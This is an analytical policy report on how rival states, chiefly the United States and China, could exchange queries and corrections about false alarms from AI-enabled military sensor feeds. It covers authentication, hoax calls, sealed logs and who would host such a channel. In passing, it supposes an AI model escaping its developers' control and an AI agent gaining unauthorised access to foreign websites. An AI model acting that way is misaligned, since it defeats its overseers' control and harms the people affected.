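B has learned from the query that A watches this base at night in bad weather, and it may guess that A's software confuses ploughs with launchers. Next winter B could exploit that confusion by sending its launchers out behind a plough. A could have revealed less by naming an area 100 km across, but then B's officer might have had to ring several bases and a few town councils, and the answer would have taken longer.

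B's officer is allowed to identify snowploughs but not to discuss launchers. If B explains every harmless vehicle and refuses to comment only on launchers, A can infer from each refusal that it has found one. To protect the launchers, B would also have to refuse some queries about harmless vehicles, which would leave A with alarms that B could easily have cleared up.

The timetable also depends on B's officer having permission to answer. If the officer had to wait for the political leadership, as Chinese officers reportedly do, the 02:40 deadline would pass without an answer. The agreed rules should state that a missed deadline means nothing, because a worried officer will otherwise read something into it. A would then be no worse off than if it had not asked, apart from what its question revealed.

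If A had scattered its bombers at 02:16, it would have needed to send a different first message, stating that it had moved them as a precaution after an unconfirmed alarm, how many had left and where they would land. B could check the number and the landing sites within an hour or so, but it might have to decide about its own launchers before then.

### A rehearsal without a rival

Governments have practised some of this. *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2026) describes a tabletop exercise that the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) ran in 2025 at regional meetings in Seoul, Geneva, Islamabad, Nairobi and New York. Government delegations and selected outside experts played officials in an escalating conflict who had two months to buy three AI-enabled systems: one for electronic warfare, one to support commanders' decisions, and a swarm of stealthy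 uncrewed craft to track an adversary's illicit shipments. The swarm's task was similar to the one that went wrong with the Chinese ship.

For each system, each participant voted for three of ten safeguards. UNIDIR converted the votes into shares within each region so that a large meeting would not outweigh a small one. For the surveillance swarm, regular performance reviews and supplier responsibility for lasting reliability got a high share of the votes in every region. Access to the training data and test records also ranked high. Many participants worried that the data would not reflect local conditions, which is roughly the problem Project Maven had in the Philippines. Independent audits got relatively few votes for any of the systems. Afina treats the votes as a sign of priorities at the meetings, not as regional positions.

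In the second half, participants reviewed a case in which an AI system had unintended consequences, both while working as intended and after a malfunction. They wanted clear procedures, the immediate suspension of the system, and a designated unit to retrace decisions, find the fault and look for outside interference. They also stressed communication with the states concerned, including neighbours, to establish or restore trust.

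Suspending a faulty weapon makes sense, but suspending a warning feed leaves a government partly blind, and reporting the suspension reveals this to a rival. Of Qi's five items, governments may therefore be least candid about the steps taken to contain an error. Saying "we have told our crews to disregard it" would be safer than saying "we have switched it off", and would reassure the other side almost as much.

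The exercise supports the general idea of notifying other states of an incident, but not any particular form of notification. Afina describes no draft messages, no response times and no team playing the rival who would have to believe the messages. The organisers also ran out of time for the second half at the European and North American meeting, the one the United States joined.

### What the incident channel may leave out

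The planned US–China channel for AI incidents might not cover most feed disputes. Bessent said in November that it would let each country quickly notify the other of serious incidents involving its own "superintelligence" models, the Trump administration's term for AI, according to Report's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026). That description might cover a chatbot that invents a nuclear cargo, but probably not a detector that distinguishes lorries from launchers. It also excludes a question about the other side's launchers, because that is not a notice about one's own model.

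Public discussion has concentrated on other dangers. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. In the same article, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether the agreed text will define an incident and who will be at each end of the channel.

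In their provisional proposal for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, Karson and Koh define an AI incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. They exclude gradual problems, such as a model that slowly gets worse. They would also not use the channel to attribute incidents, exchange intelligence or discuss incidents clearly attributed to a state.

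This proposal only partly covers corrections. If a detector has been getting worse since autumn and raises a false alarm one night in January, the alarm may meet the definition of an incident, but the gradual decline does not. The proposal excludes A's query about the snowploughs, because an answer about activity at a missile base is intelligence. A side could report interference while the source is unknown, but not once both sides are sure that a state was responsible. Advance notices are not incidents, though they might count as the routine exchanges that Karson and Koh want so that the channel stays in practice.

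These exclusions are reasonable because China has repeatedly left calls on military lines unanswered during political disputes, and it would probably also ignore a channel full of accusations and questions about missile bases. A narrow channel may prevent more harm than a broad one if China is more likely to answer it.

The excluded disputes could go to existing defence channels. In another IAPS proposal, *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren suggest adapting these channels, including the Defense Telephone Link (DTL), for military AI issues "in the physical world". They also suggest a standing dialogue to agree on definitions, share information routinely, set notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. The two proposals, both co-written by Karson Elmgren, can be combined, so that questions about AI models go to a new civilian channel and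 questions about flagged launchers go to the existing military lines. This division is sensible provided that the adaptation removes the DTL's 48-hour notice period, because otherwise the most urgent questions would go to the slowest line.

Neither Qi nor the IAPS researchers, Karson and Koh, want officers to argue about blame during an incident, but only Qi would let an officer state a preliminary view of who was responsible. A field for the cause that accepts "unknown" as an answer should suit both. They differ more over military content. Qi writes about the two armed forces and discusses codes of conduct for military AI, while Karson and Koh want a channel that avoids the military's disputes.

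### How many messages are too many

A's hypothetical launcher feed raises about 101 alarms a day. If A queried B about each one, and B's duty officer took ten minutes to answer, B would spend nearly 17 hours a day on the phone to its own bases. If forty alarms came in one night, B would need almost seven hours to answer them all and might reach the important one last.

A separate threshold for sending messages would reduce their number without hiding any launchers from A. In an invented example, A's analysts dismiss 99 of every 100 alarms after looking at the images, which leaves about one a day. If one in fifty of those is worrying enough for somebody to propose moving forces, A would have about seven queries a year to send, few enough for B's officers to take seriously.

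The two governments may find it hard to agree on a threshold in words. In September the United States proposed notices of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but Bessent did not explain how the system would work, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Huxiu reports that the two sides disagree over who would decide whether a threat was serious enough, and that China does not want one side to set the threshold alone. This is a commentator's account of closed talks and may be wrong in its details, but "serious" has no fixed meaning, and each government would more readily call the other's incidents serious than its own.

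Force movements are easier to agree on, because both sides can often see them. An agreement could require a correction whenever a state had sent aircraft, ships or launchers out of their bases because of an alarm it now doubted. That rule would have covered the warplanes sent after the Chinese ship. Queries need a different rule, because they are meant to get an answer before anything moves. They could be optional, since a state that wants an answer will ask without a treaty requiring it.

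A could abuse optional queries, though, by asking about every vehicle at every base and working out B's routines from the replies. Limiting the number of queries per month would give A a reason to save them for real doubts. The limit would have to rise during a crisis, when A would have more alarms and more of them would be correct.

A threshold based on harm would err in the other direction. Karson and Koh's definition requires danger to life or property and an urgent, large-scale response. Most feed errors endanger nobody until somebody acts on them, and by then the best time to send a message has passed. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* proposes a framework that partly avoids this problem. It has a five-level scale of harm, but near misses can justify an alert if they reveal risks that matter to other countries or developers. The framework also includes a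 check on whether to judge an incident alone or as part of a pattern. Ten brief jumps in ship positions over a month might each be trivial but together show that somebody was testing a spoofing device.

Karson and Koh mention a three-tier system for deciding when and how to use their channel but do not describe the tiers. They draw on a distinction that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, makes between information sharing, incident reporting and incident response in NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Information sharing is continuous and serves learning and prevention. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated authority about an event that meets set criteria. Karson and Koh replace "reporting" with "notification" because their channel is voluntary and "reporting" suggests regulation.

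If the tiers for feeds followed those activities, advance notices and test messages might go out on ordinary days and need only a receipt. Corrections, queries and interference reports would use the short form and set a time for the next message. Once forces on both sides had moved, the duty officers would open a live line and keep it open until the aircraft had returned, because each new alarm could then be a reaction to the last one.

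## Authentication, honesty and secrecy in the messages

When B's message about the snowploughs arrives, A's watch officer has to decide whether B really sent it and whether to believe it. Before sending it, B's officer had to decide how much B could safely reveal. The details that would convince A are often the ones B most wants to keep secret, so solving one problem can make another worse.

### The threat India never made

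On 28 November 2008, while gunmen were still attacking Mumbai, a man claiming to be India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, telephoned Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari. He threatened military action unless Pakistan acted against the people behind the attack. According to Dawn, the president's staff had skipped the usual checks because of the tension. Pakistan's air force went to its highest alert and flew patrols with live ammunition. US Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice phoned the real Mukherjee, who denied making the call. The alarm lasted about 24 hours.

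The staff had some evidence, since the phone had displayed a Delhi number. Pakistan's information minister called it "a verified official phone number" of the Indian foreign ministry, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *India dismisses hoax call claim* (2008). But a caller can make a phone display someone else's number, and Indian officials hinted that this had happened.

The normal procedure might well have exposed the hoax. Staff were supposed to take down the number and the message, consult the foreign ministry, involve the embassy and then call back on the number given. That call would have reached the real ministry if staff used the number on the display, but might have reached an accomplice if they used one the man dictated. Calling back on a number the staff already hold is safer. The same caller also tried to reach Rice, but American checks stopped him.

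The hoax then led to a quarrel. In *Statement by External Affairs Minister, Mr. Pranab Mukherjee* (2008), the minister accused people in Pakistan of using the call to divert attention from the attack on Mumbai. Some Pakistani officials believed that the caller worked in Mukherjee's own ministry.

*Playing Telephone* (Walker, 2022) lists 20 hoax calls that reached national leaders and other senior figures from 2003 onwards. Two Russian comedians known as Vovan and Lexus made most of them. The pair deny long-running allegations that they work with Russian intelligence. Walker blames procedure more than technology for these failures. For example, before the call to Britain's defence secretary in 2022, someone posing as a Ukrainian embassy aide emailed a government department, which simply forwarded the message to the defence ministry.

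In 2026 the pair fooled Thanos Dokos, the Greek prime minister's national security adviser, on a video call in which one of them posed as a senior Ukrainian official, Rustem Umerov. They built the hoax around a real incident in May, when an uncrewed vessel turned up off the island of Lefkada. The Greek Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Briefing of diplomatic correspondents* (2026) called this "an extremely serious incident". The fake Umerov warned that more Ukrainian drones would enter Greek waters, according to the Greek site Dnews. Somebody could forge a notification about a stray drone in a similar way. A forged query could also collect secrets. The main Greek opposition party said that Dokos had revealed foreign trips by the head of Greek intelligence, the Ukrainian outlet NV reported, though the government said he had disclosed nothing classified.

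A familiar voice is no longer much of a safeguard. In June 2025 an impostor set up a Signal account in the name of US Secretary of State Marco Rubio and sent AI-generated voice and text messages to three foreign ministers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Rubio Impostor Used AI, Signal to Contact Foreign Officials* (2025). Those were recordings, so a sceptical minister could have asked for a conversation. But ITPro's *Deepfake voice calls are taking off, here’s what to do* quotes a security consultant who says that criminals can now clone a voice live and answer questions as they come. A fake Singaporean prime minister on a Zoom call helped to cheat one victim out of US$3.8 million, Beltran (2026) reports in *Southeast Asia’s scammers’ new disguise?*

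### Checking the sender

Walker recommended voice recognition software in 2022. In 2025, Steins, writing for the same institute, rated voice the easiest of four biometric checks to misuse.

| Check | Security | Ease of use between states | Risk of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voiceprint | Medium | High | High |
| Retina or iris scan | High | Medium | Low |
| Fingerprint | Medium to high | High | Medium to low |
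| Face recognition | Medium | Medium | Medium |

These ratings are Steins's judgements and are not backed by test results. Fingerprints look like the best compromise, but all four methods share a practical difficulty. Checking a fingerprint requires a stored copy, and no military will give a rival the prints of its duty officers. Steins proposes that each side's own device scan the sender, which keeps the prints in the sender's country, but the receiver then has to trust a device in the other country.

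The receiver most needs to know that the message came from the other government's machine, which a digital signature can show. Each government creates two matching keys, which are very long numbers, keeps one secret and gives the other to its counterpart in person. The sending machine uses the secret key to compute a signature from the message. The receiving machine checks the signature with the other key, and the check fails if anyone has altered a character or signed with a different key. An impostor could still record a genuine message and resend it later, so every message also needs a time and a serial number. These checks don't show that the officer had permission to write or was telling the truth.

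Signatures also protect only those who use the official line. If that line needs 48 hours' notice, as the Defense Telephone Link reportedly does, someone in a hurry will be tempted to try a mobile phone or a messaging app instead, and their counterpart will be tempted to answer.

Steins also proposes a worldwide mesh of relay stations to back up existing hotlines in case somebody cuts them. The mesh would pass messages along by satellite, low-bandwidth relay or land link, without needing GPS or the internet. If one station failed, the message would take another route. Engineers would harden the stations against an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can wreck electronics. Steins accepts that the mesh would be expensive and that rivals might see it as escalatory, presumably because a government that can still communicate after a nuclear explosion can also keep fighting. Signatures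 would be more important because messages would pass through more equipment that neither side owns.

In a reply to Sisson, Colin Kahl proposes that the United States and China promise not to use AI to simulate or manipulate communications on their official channels, and that they agree on ways to verify text and voice. Verification would be more useful than the promise, which would not bind comedians or criminals, and a government that broke it could blame them. Limiting the promise to AI would also be odd, since a faked phone number was apparently enough to deceive in 2008. Still, both governments would lose a useful channel if either began forging messages on it, so they would give up little by making the promise, and it might restrain their intelligence services.

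### Why a denial changes so little

Suppose the message is genuine. Two independent sensors have flagged a launcher leaving B's base, and in the earlier example such a joint alarm had a 47% chance of being real. B writes that no launcher has moved, but it would write the same thing if it were preparing an attack.

Suppose B denies a movement in 99% of the cases where no launcher has moved and in 90% of the cases where one has. Out of 1,000 such alarms, 470 are real and 530 are false. B denies 423 of the real ones and about 525 of the false ones, so A receives about 948 denials. A launcher has moved in 423 of these cases, or 45%, so a denial lowers A's estimate from 47% to 45%.

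Suppose that B instead parks all its launchers outside their garages while A's satellite passes over. An innocent B might manage this only 80% of the time, because some launchers may be in pieces for repair or the generals may refuse. A B that had sent a launcher out might manage it 5% of the time, by rushing the vehicle back or putting out a convincing dummy. Of the 1,000 alarms, 424 false ones and about 24 real ones would end with a full display. A's estimate of the chance that the alarm is real falls to 24 out of 448, or about 5%.

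The denial multiplies A's starting odds by 0.90/0.99, which is close to 1, while the display multiplies them by 0.05/0.80, or one sixteenth.

| What A learns | Chance of this if a launcher moved | Chance of this if none moved | A's new estimate that one moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| B denies it | 90% | 99% | 45% |
| B displays its launchers | 5% | 80% | 5% |
| A asks for a display and B does not give one | 95% | 20% | 81% |
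| B displays launchers, but is good at making dummies | 40% | 80% | 31% |

All these percentages are invented, and the last two rows show how much the results depend on them. Asking for a display is also risky, because in 106 of the 1,000 cases B has moved nothing but still fails to produce its launchers, which leaves A far more worried than before it asked. A display can show whether a launcher has moved, but not why.

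The START treaty of 1991 provides a precedent for the display. It allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to ask each other to show road-mobile launchers in the open for satellites within 12 hours. That was fast enough for checking a treaty but would be too slow for most false alarms. In a crisis it would also be dangerous, because launchers lined up in the open are easy to destroy, and B would be least willing to show them when its fear of A was greatest.

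A smaller act may be enough. If A's drone is still watching the snowploughs, B could tell the drivers to turn round and clear a second strip of road. This takes a few minutes and exposes no launchers, and a missile launcher can't do it. Flashing the headlights would be much weaker evidence, because a launcher has headlights too.

A can do the same for B. If A has scattered its bombers over a false alarm, B would learn more from seeing them fly home than from any explanation of the software. A may be less willing to recall them while its own staff still have doubts.

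### "The AI did it"

Governments have lied about accidents. After the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960, the United States said that a weather research aircraft had gone missing after its pilot reported trouble with his oxygen. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, then revealed that the pilot was alive and in Soviet custody. In 2023 China said that its balloon over the United States was a civilian weather craft that the wind had blown off course. The United States called it a spy balloon, but some American officials later came to think that the wind really had blown it off its planned route, so China's message may have been true about the accident even if it was false about the balloon's purpose.

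Blaming software is harder to disprove, because no pilot can be produced to contradict the claim. It is also believable, since detectors do fail in strange ways, and no officer has to take the blame. The Greek government attributed the Dokos call to extremely advanced AI. Vovan answered that the pair had just written to Dokos's office from a Gmail account, according to To Vima's *Russian Pranksters Mock Athens Over Dokos Hoax Call*. Both accounts could be true, if the email got them the appointment and AI supplied the face. But the Greek government left out the email, and competent office staff could have stopped the hoax at that stage.

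B can test such an excuse by watching whether A acts as though it were true. Software faults repeat wherever the same software runs, so if A blames a detector that confuses ploughs with launchers, it should also stop moving forces at its other bases on the basis of that detector's output.

A pattern of incidents can also help B judge whether A's explanations are honest. Suppose one of A's drones strays into B's airspace three times, each time over a missile base, and A always blames a navigation fault. If only one in twenty of the places the drone could have strayed to is worth photographing, chance alone would produce that run once in 8,000 times. Before concluding that A is lying, B should rule out a shared cause, such as a jammer beside the base that could pull every drone off course in the same place.

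Repeated dealings give a government some reason to be honest, since the other side will be less likely to believe it after discovering a lie. The effect on a single message is limited. If fear of exposure cut B's false denials from 90% to 60%, a denial would lower A's estimate only from 47% to 35%. Some governments that stopped lying would not answer instead, and a rule against drawing conclusions from a missed deadline would protect them. A government about to launch a surprise attack would hardly care about its reputation for honest notifications. Reputation should encourage honesty more in incidents involving strayed drones and jammed ships, where both sides expect to be dealing with each other a month later.

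A crisis channel also needs a way to find out who lied. In August 2022, India dismissed three air force officers over the launch of the BrahMos missile that had landed in Pakistan five months earlier. The dismissals were stronger evidence than a statement, and they fit an accident better than a test of Pakistan's defences. Pakistan still called India's response inadequate and repeated its demand for a joint inquiry. India had investigated itself, and a government could dismiss three officers to support a false story if the stakes were high enough.

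A standard of responsibility like the one Kahn proposes for drones would make the excuse less attractive, but it would also give honest states less reason to report faults that nobody else had noticed.

### What a correction gives away

Even a short message can point to a secret source. In March 2025 the US national security adviser, Michael Waltz, wrote in a group chat that the military had identified a senior Houthi leader walking into his girlfriend's building. Brookings' *Signalgate and the use of commercial apps in government* recounts that reporters later learned the information came from Israeli intelligence collection, and that the Israelis were unhappy that their capabilities had become public.

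A's query about the snowploughs revealed where a sensor was looking and when, and small details can reveal more. Satellites follow predictable orbits, so an exact time may be enough to identify the satellite. A description of the object can suggest how sharp the images are, so "three large vehicles" reveals less than "three vehicles with eight axles". If A admits that snow caused the error, B learns that snowy weather is a good time to move its launchers.

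B can also learn from the queries A doesn't send. It could drive a dummy launcher out of the gate on ten nights and note which nights A asked about it. The nights without a question would suggest when A's feed had gaps. A could guard against this by not asking about some of its real sightings, but then it wouldn't get B's explanations for them.

Kahl writes in the Sisson collection that the openness needed to build confidence in military AI may create real or perceived vulnerabilities and raise fears of espionage, which can deter governments from reaching an agreement. Steins lists the exposure of sensitive military activity as the main drawback of confidence-building measures, which are steps that make a state's military conduct easier for others to predict. Several methods could reduce this exposure, though none eliminates it.

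| Method | What it keeps secret | When it helps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse data | Exact times, places and image quality | Within minutes | The other side has more to check |
| Commercial imagery | The military's own sensors | Hours, sometimes days | No picture may exist for the right moment |
| Sealed logs | Everything until the opening | Months or years later | A log can be false when it is sealed |
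| Trusted third party | Each side's data from the other | Hours to months | Somebody else holds both sides' secrets |

To make its data coarse, A rounds it, giving a large area and a half-hour window instead of a point and a minute. The rounding has to follow a grid that both sides fixed in advance, because if A draws a new 20-kilometre square around each sighting, B can look for the target in the middle of the square. With a fixed grid, B can't tell whether a sighting was near the edge of a square or in the centre.

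Commercial satellite imagery lets A show B a picture that anybody could have bought, without admitting that its own drone was there. Some commercial satellites use radar, which can take images at night and through cloud. But a satellite may not have passed over at the right time, and A could choose the picture that suits its story. B should get the image directly from the company, because images are easy to fabricate.

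### Logs that stay sealed

Sun Chenghao wants crisis channels to include technical checks that distinguish faults from attacks, but does not say how they would work. The obvious method, handing over the system's records, would reveal nearly everything that A wants to hide.

A sealed log is a partial answer. It uses a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, changing one letter gives a completely different string, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the file. On the night of the alarm, A runs its log through the function and sends B only the string. A year later, when the sensor matters less, A hands over the log. B runs the same calculation, and if the strings match, B knows that A has not altered the log since that night.

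If the log is short, B could guess its contents and check each guess by running it through the function, so A should first add a long random number to the file. A could also prepare two logs, one showing software as the cause and the other showing weather, send a string for each, and later open whichever was more convenient. To prevent this, the rules should allow one string per system per day, with each day's file including the string from the day before. A could seal each page separately if it wanted to open one and keep the rest closed, though B would wonder what the closed pages contained.

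The seal doesn't show that the log was honest when A made it. A state planning to blame its software could write a false record before the attack. Even an honest log would show what the detector reported, and perhaps who accepted the alarm, but not why a general then sent the bombers. Sealed logs would therefore not give Sun's channel what it needs on the night of the attack, but they would make lying riskier because reviewers could examine them later.

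In the Chinese text of *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (2026), Sun writes that nuclear and other strategic weapons are too sensitive for either side to be open about them soon, and that dialogue is harder still because verification is difficult and the two sides lack trust. A first agreement on sealed logs might therefore be easier to reach if it covered stray drones or ships that report false positions rather than feeds used to find missile launchers.

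### Letting somebody else look

A trusted third party could examine both sides' records and report only whether the records matched. B could then confirm that A's software had raised a false alarm, without seeing the images. This could suit a review after an incident like the BrahMos launch, where Pakistan wanted to see more than India would show. But the third party would hold both rivals' secrets, which would make it an attractive target for spies, and each rival would suspect it of favouring the other.

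An outsider may find it easier to carry messages than to hold data. In 2008 Rice put the question to Mukherjee directly, without passing on any sensor records. The Americans also knew that somebody using Mukherjee's name had just failed to get through to Rice. Neither India nor Pakistan had that evidence on its own.

An outsider carrying messages between A and B can be fooled too. In July 2026, Vovan and Lexus got through to the secretary general of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe by posing as Armenia's prime minister, according to 1news.az's *Генсек ОБСЕ пообещал Пашиняну сместить Гарегина II*. The outsider would need the same signatures and call-back numbers as A's and B's own duty officers.

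## Which institutions would run the channel

The channel's host would have to look after those keys and call-back numbers and keep staff on duty at all hours to receive messages. Researchers have suggested three kinds of host. An IAPS paper proposes that civilian agencies run a US–China channel for AI incidents, because governments usually cut military contacts first, though it proposes adapting defence channels for incidents in the physical world. Tianjiao Jiang, a Chinese scholar, proposes a dedicated military hotline. Nicolò Miotto, who works on European security, would build on the Vienna Document, a set of confidence-building measures adopted by the 57 members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE).

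The United States and China have already partly decided which institutions would run the channel. In September 2026, the officials who run their trade talks took charge of a new AI dialogue, and China announced that the two militaries would sign a separate agreement on crisis communication.

### What Washington and Beijing have put in writing

Xi's state visit ended on Friday, 25 September, and each government published its own list of results within about a day. The American list is *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (White House, 2026). The lists nearly match on AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both lists, which announce a dialogue on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name, and China's State Council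 calls it AI. The announcements do not define an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was also unclear what kinds of notification each side would give.

Only the Chinese account includes the military agreement. Xinhua's *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) reports that, in addition to the eight listed outcomes, the two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". The White House left the agreement off its list, and neither the Pentagon nor the US Indo-Pacific Command had publicly confirmed it by 27 September, according to United Daily News' *中美兩軍擬簽危機溝通備忘錄*, a Taiwanese report that relays South China Morning Post reporting.

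| Arrangement | Who leads it | What it covers | Does the public account mention surveillance data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue, September 2026 | The heads of the two trade teams | Risks and benefits of AI | No |
| AI incident channel, September 2026 | Not announced | "Incidents", undefined | No |
| Promised memorandum, September 2026 | The two militaries | Crisis communication and prevention | No |
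| Working group, 2–3 November 2026 | Defence officials | Extra channels, avoiding miscalculation | No |
| Understanding of 19 November 2026 | The two presidents | Human involvement in military decisions that use AI | No |

A Chinese commerce ministry statement in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* describes the trade teams' role. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent lead both the trade talks and the AI dialogue, and they had already held the dialogue's first session by late September. Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* was therefore wrong to describe the November talks as inaugural.

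The two sides confirmed 27 November as the date of the next session, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. It is unclear whether they met. Two topics raised for the dialogue have little to do with military targeting. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri suggested in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent also expected them to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

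China's negotiators seem to want more detailed rules for the incident channel than the Americans have described. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：中美11月AI对话可聚焦风险分类分级标准等议题* relays an account of their aims from a social media outlet of China's state broadcaster. According to the outlet, they planned to discuss how to grade risks, which incidents to report, how quickly to report them, and what information to share. The outlet also wanted consequences for a side that failed to report. This demand is striking because China has often left American calls unanswered, but it fits the pattern that China communicates when it needs the information. For example, China would want to know at once if an American AI model escaped its developers' control.

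Trump has been less enthusiastic. On 29 September he said that he did not want to govern AI jointly with Xi, because doing so would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese rivals. He had also told reporters "I'm not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A notice that something has gone wrong need not reveal how a model works, so Trump's position leaves room for an incident channel, but less room for explaining why a detector failed.

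### The memorandum and the military talks

On 2 and 3 November, officials from the two defence ministries met in Washington as the Crisis Communications and Prevention Working Group. China's defence ministry counts this as the group's fourth meeting, according to Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026). Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), a summary of the Pentagon's account, describes the talks as annual. UA.News mistakenly called the meeting the group's first, perhaps because it was the first since China announced the memorandum.

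The American account mentions additional channels and ways to communicate "expediently and effectively", while the Chinese account mentions avoiding misunderstanding and miscalculation. Either description would cover a false alarm in a data feed, but also almost any other military incident.

Two weeks later the memorandum was still under negotiation. Kommersant's *США и Китай пытаются согласовать военный меморандум*, relaying the South China Morning Post, reported that China had proposed it and was keen to sign, while the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagreed about how much it should cover. Info7's *Estados Unidos y China negocian pacto ante crisis militares* reported at about the same time that neither government had published the procedures, the obligations, or the names of the officials who could activate a channel. China's account of the presidents' meeting on 19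 November, Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), does not mention the memorandum and says only that the two sides will draw up an action plan for "constructive strategic stability". It is unclear whether the militaries have signed since then.

The South China Morning Post listed three things the memorandum might do: create a new hotline, set procedures for the existing lines, or define the events that trigger consultation. Procedures would probably help most with faulty feeds. A new line would have the same delays as the Defense Telephone Link (DTL) if callers had to give 48 hours' notice and the officer who answered needed permission to speak. A rule that let duty officers on existing lines send and answer a short form at any hour would remove both delays, even if the rule weren't specific to AI.

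The understanding of 19 November would not help with either delay. Bessent told CNBC it was that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", Reuters reported in The Straits Times, but no written statement contained the understanding. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi says that AI must always remain under human control but does not mention military use. According to *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI* (張, 2026), Trump told NBC that the two leaders favoured at least minimal limits on AI but had not discussed definitions.

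In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that people must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that Bessent's version covers more kinds of operations, and asks whether a commander could approve an operation once or would have to confirm every strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

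On any of these readings, the understanding covers the decision but not the data. It also doesn't require either government to tell the other about an error.

### Could a civilian ministry do it?

The table compares the three kinds of host for a message about a feed. The entries are judgements based on the cases and proposals, since nobody has tested the hosts against each other.

| Host | Speed | Expertise | Access to classified feeds | Survival in a crisis |
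|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian ministries | Slower, because messages pass through more offices | AI models and companies | Whatever the military passes on | Perhaps better, but exposed to trade disputes |
| Militaries | Minutes, if officers may answer | Sensors and forces | Direct, for the right unit | Poor so far between the US and China |
| International body | Hours or days | Definitions, reviews, shared interference data | Whatever members submit | The office stays open, but members can ignore it |

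Some evidence supports the view in the IAPS paper that military contacts are the more fragile. Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the Indo-Pacific, met General Yang Zhibin of China's Eastern Theater Command in Canada in August 2026, ending a two-year gap in contact at that level. During those two years, the trade teams kept meeting even while they fought over tariffs.

But China has cut civilian contacts too. After Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, it cancelled three sets of military talks and, on the same day, suspended cooperation with the United States in five civilian areas, including climate change and narcotics. Trade disputes could also disrupt a channel run by trade officials. On 16 November 2026, eleven days before the AI dialogue was due to meet, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries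 both objected. A trade negotiator seems more likely than an officer at a warning centre to postpone an AI meeting over such a dispute.

A civilian channel may also survive partly because it carries no military business. If A's Treasury started asking B's vice premier about vehicles at a missile base, the disputes that interrupt military contacts could interrupt the civilian channel too. The IAPS proposal excludes intelligence exchange from its channel, apparently for this reason.

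The delay from adding civilian desks depends on how well each government staffs them. In the snowplough example, A's watch officer wrote directly to B's duty officer at 02:18 and had an answer at 02:29. Routing the query and the answer through both governments' civilian desks would add four handovers. At five minutes each, the answer would arrive at 02:49, after A's deadline and one minute before the satellite passed overhead. At two minutes each, it would arrive at 02:37, in time to be useful. Two minutes is plausible for a desk that does nothing else, but not for an official who has to be woken up and needs thermal cameras explained.

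The staff would also need to understand military software and how forces had responded to its errors. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told VOA that an incident channel would probably need dedicated technical staff, perhaps at existing AI safety institutions or new regulators. He thinks the likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in the other country. People who study such agents could explain an agent's behaviour to their counterparts, but few of them would know why a drone's software mistakes snowploughs for launchers, or whether anyone had moved bombers because of it.

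Triolo adds that each government would first need to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. A law requiring this would not cover the armed forces, and a civilian desk can notify a rival only of the military errors they admit to. After the Minab strike, some Pentagon staff reportedly knew within hours that the United States was responsible, while the president was suggesting in public that Iran might be. A civilian desk that relied on the public position could have unknowingly sent Iran a false message.

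One compromise would be for the civilian ministries to run the line without reading the messages. A's military could encrypt its query so that only B's military could open it, and the two civilian desks would forward it. The desks would know that a message had passed and could press for an answer, but they would not need clearance for the location of A's drone because they could not read it. This would solve the problem of access to secrets, though it would not help if a government had decided to stop talking to the other side's military.

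The two countries can choose different kinds of host. Diplomats run the American risk reduction centre and the defence ministry runs the Russian one, and the two centres have worked together through years of very poor relations. But they have mostly exchanged notices of planned events, so there is much less evidence of how well this arrangement handles urgent questions.

### A desk inside each military

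Jiang's dedicated hotline would put the message closer to the people who understand it. This was an advantage of the Syrian line, where the American officers worked in the centre that controlled the aircraft and could call off a strike as soon as they got the message.

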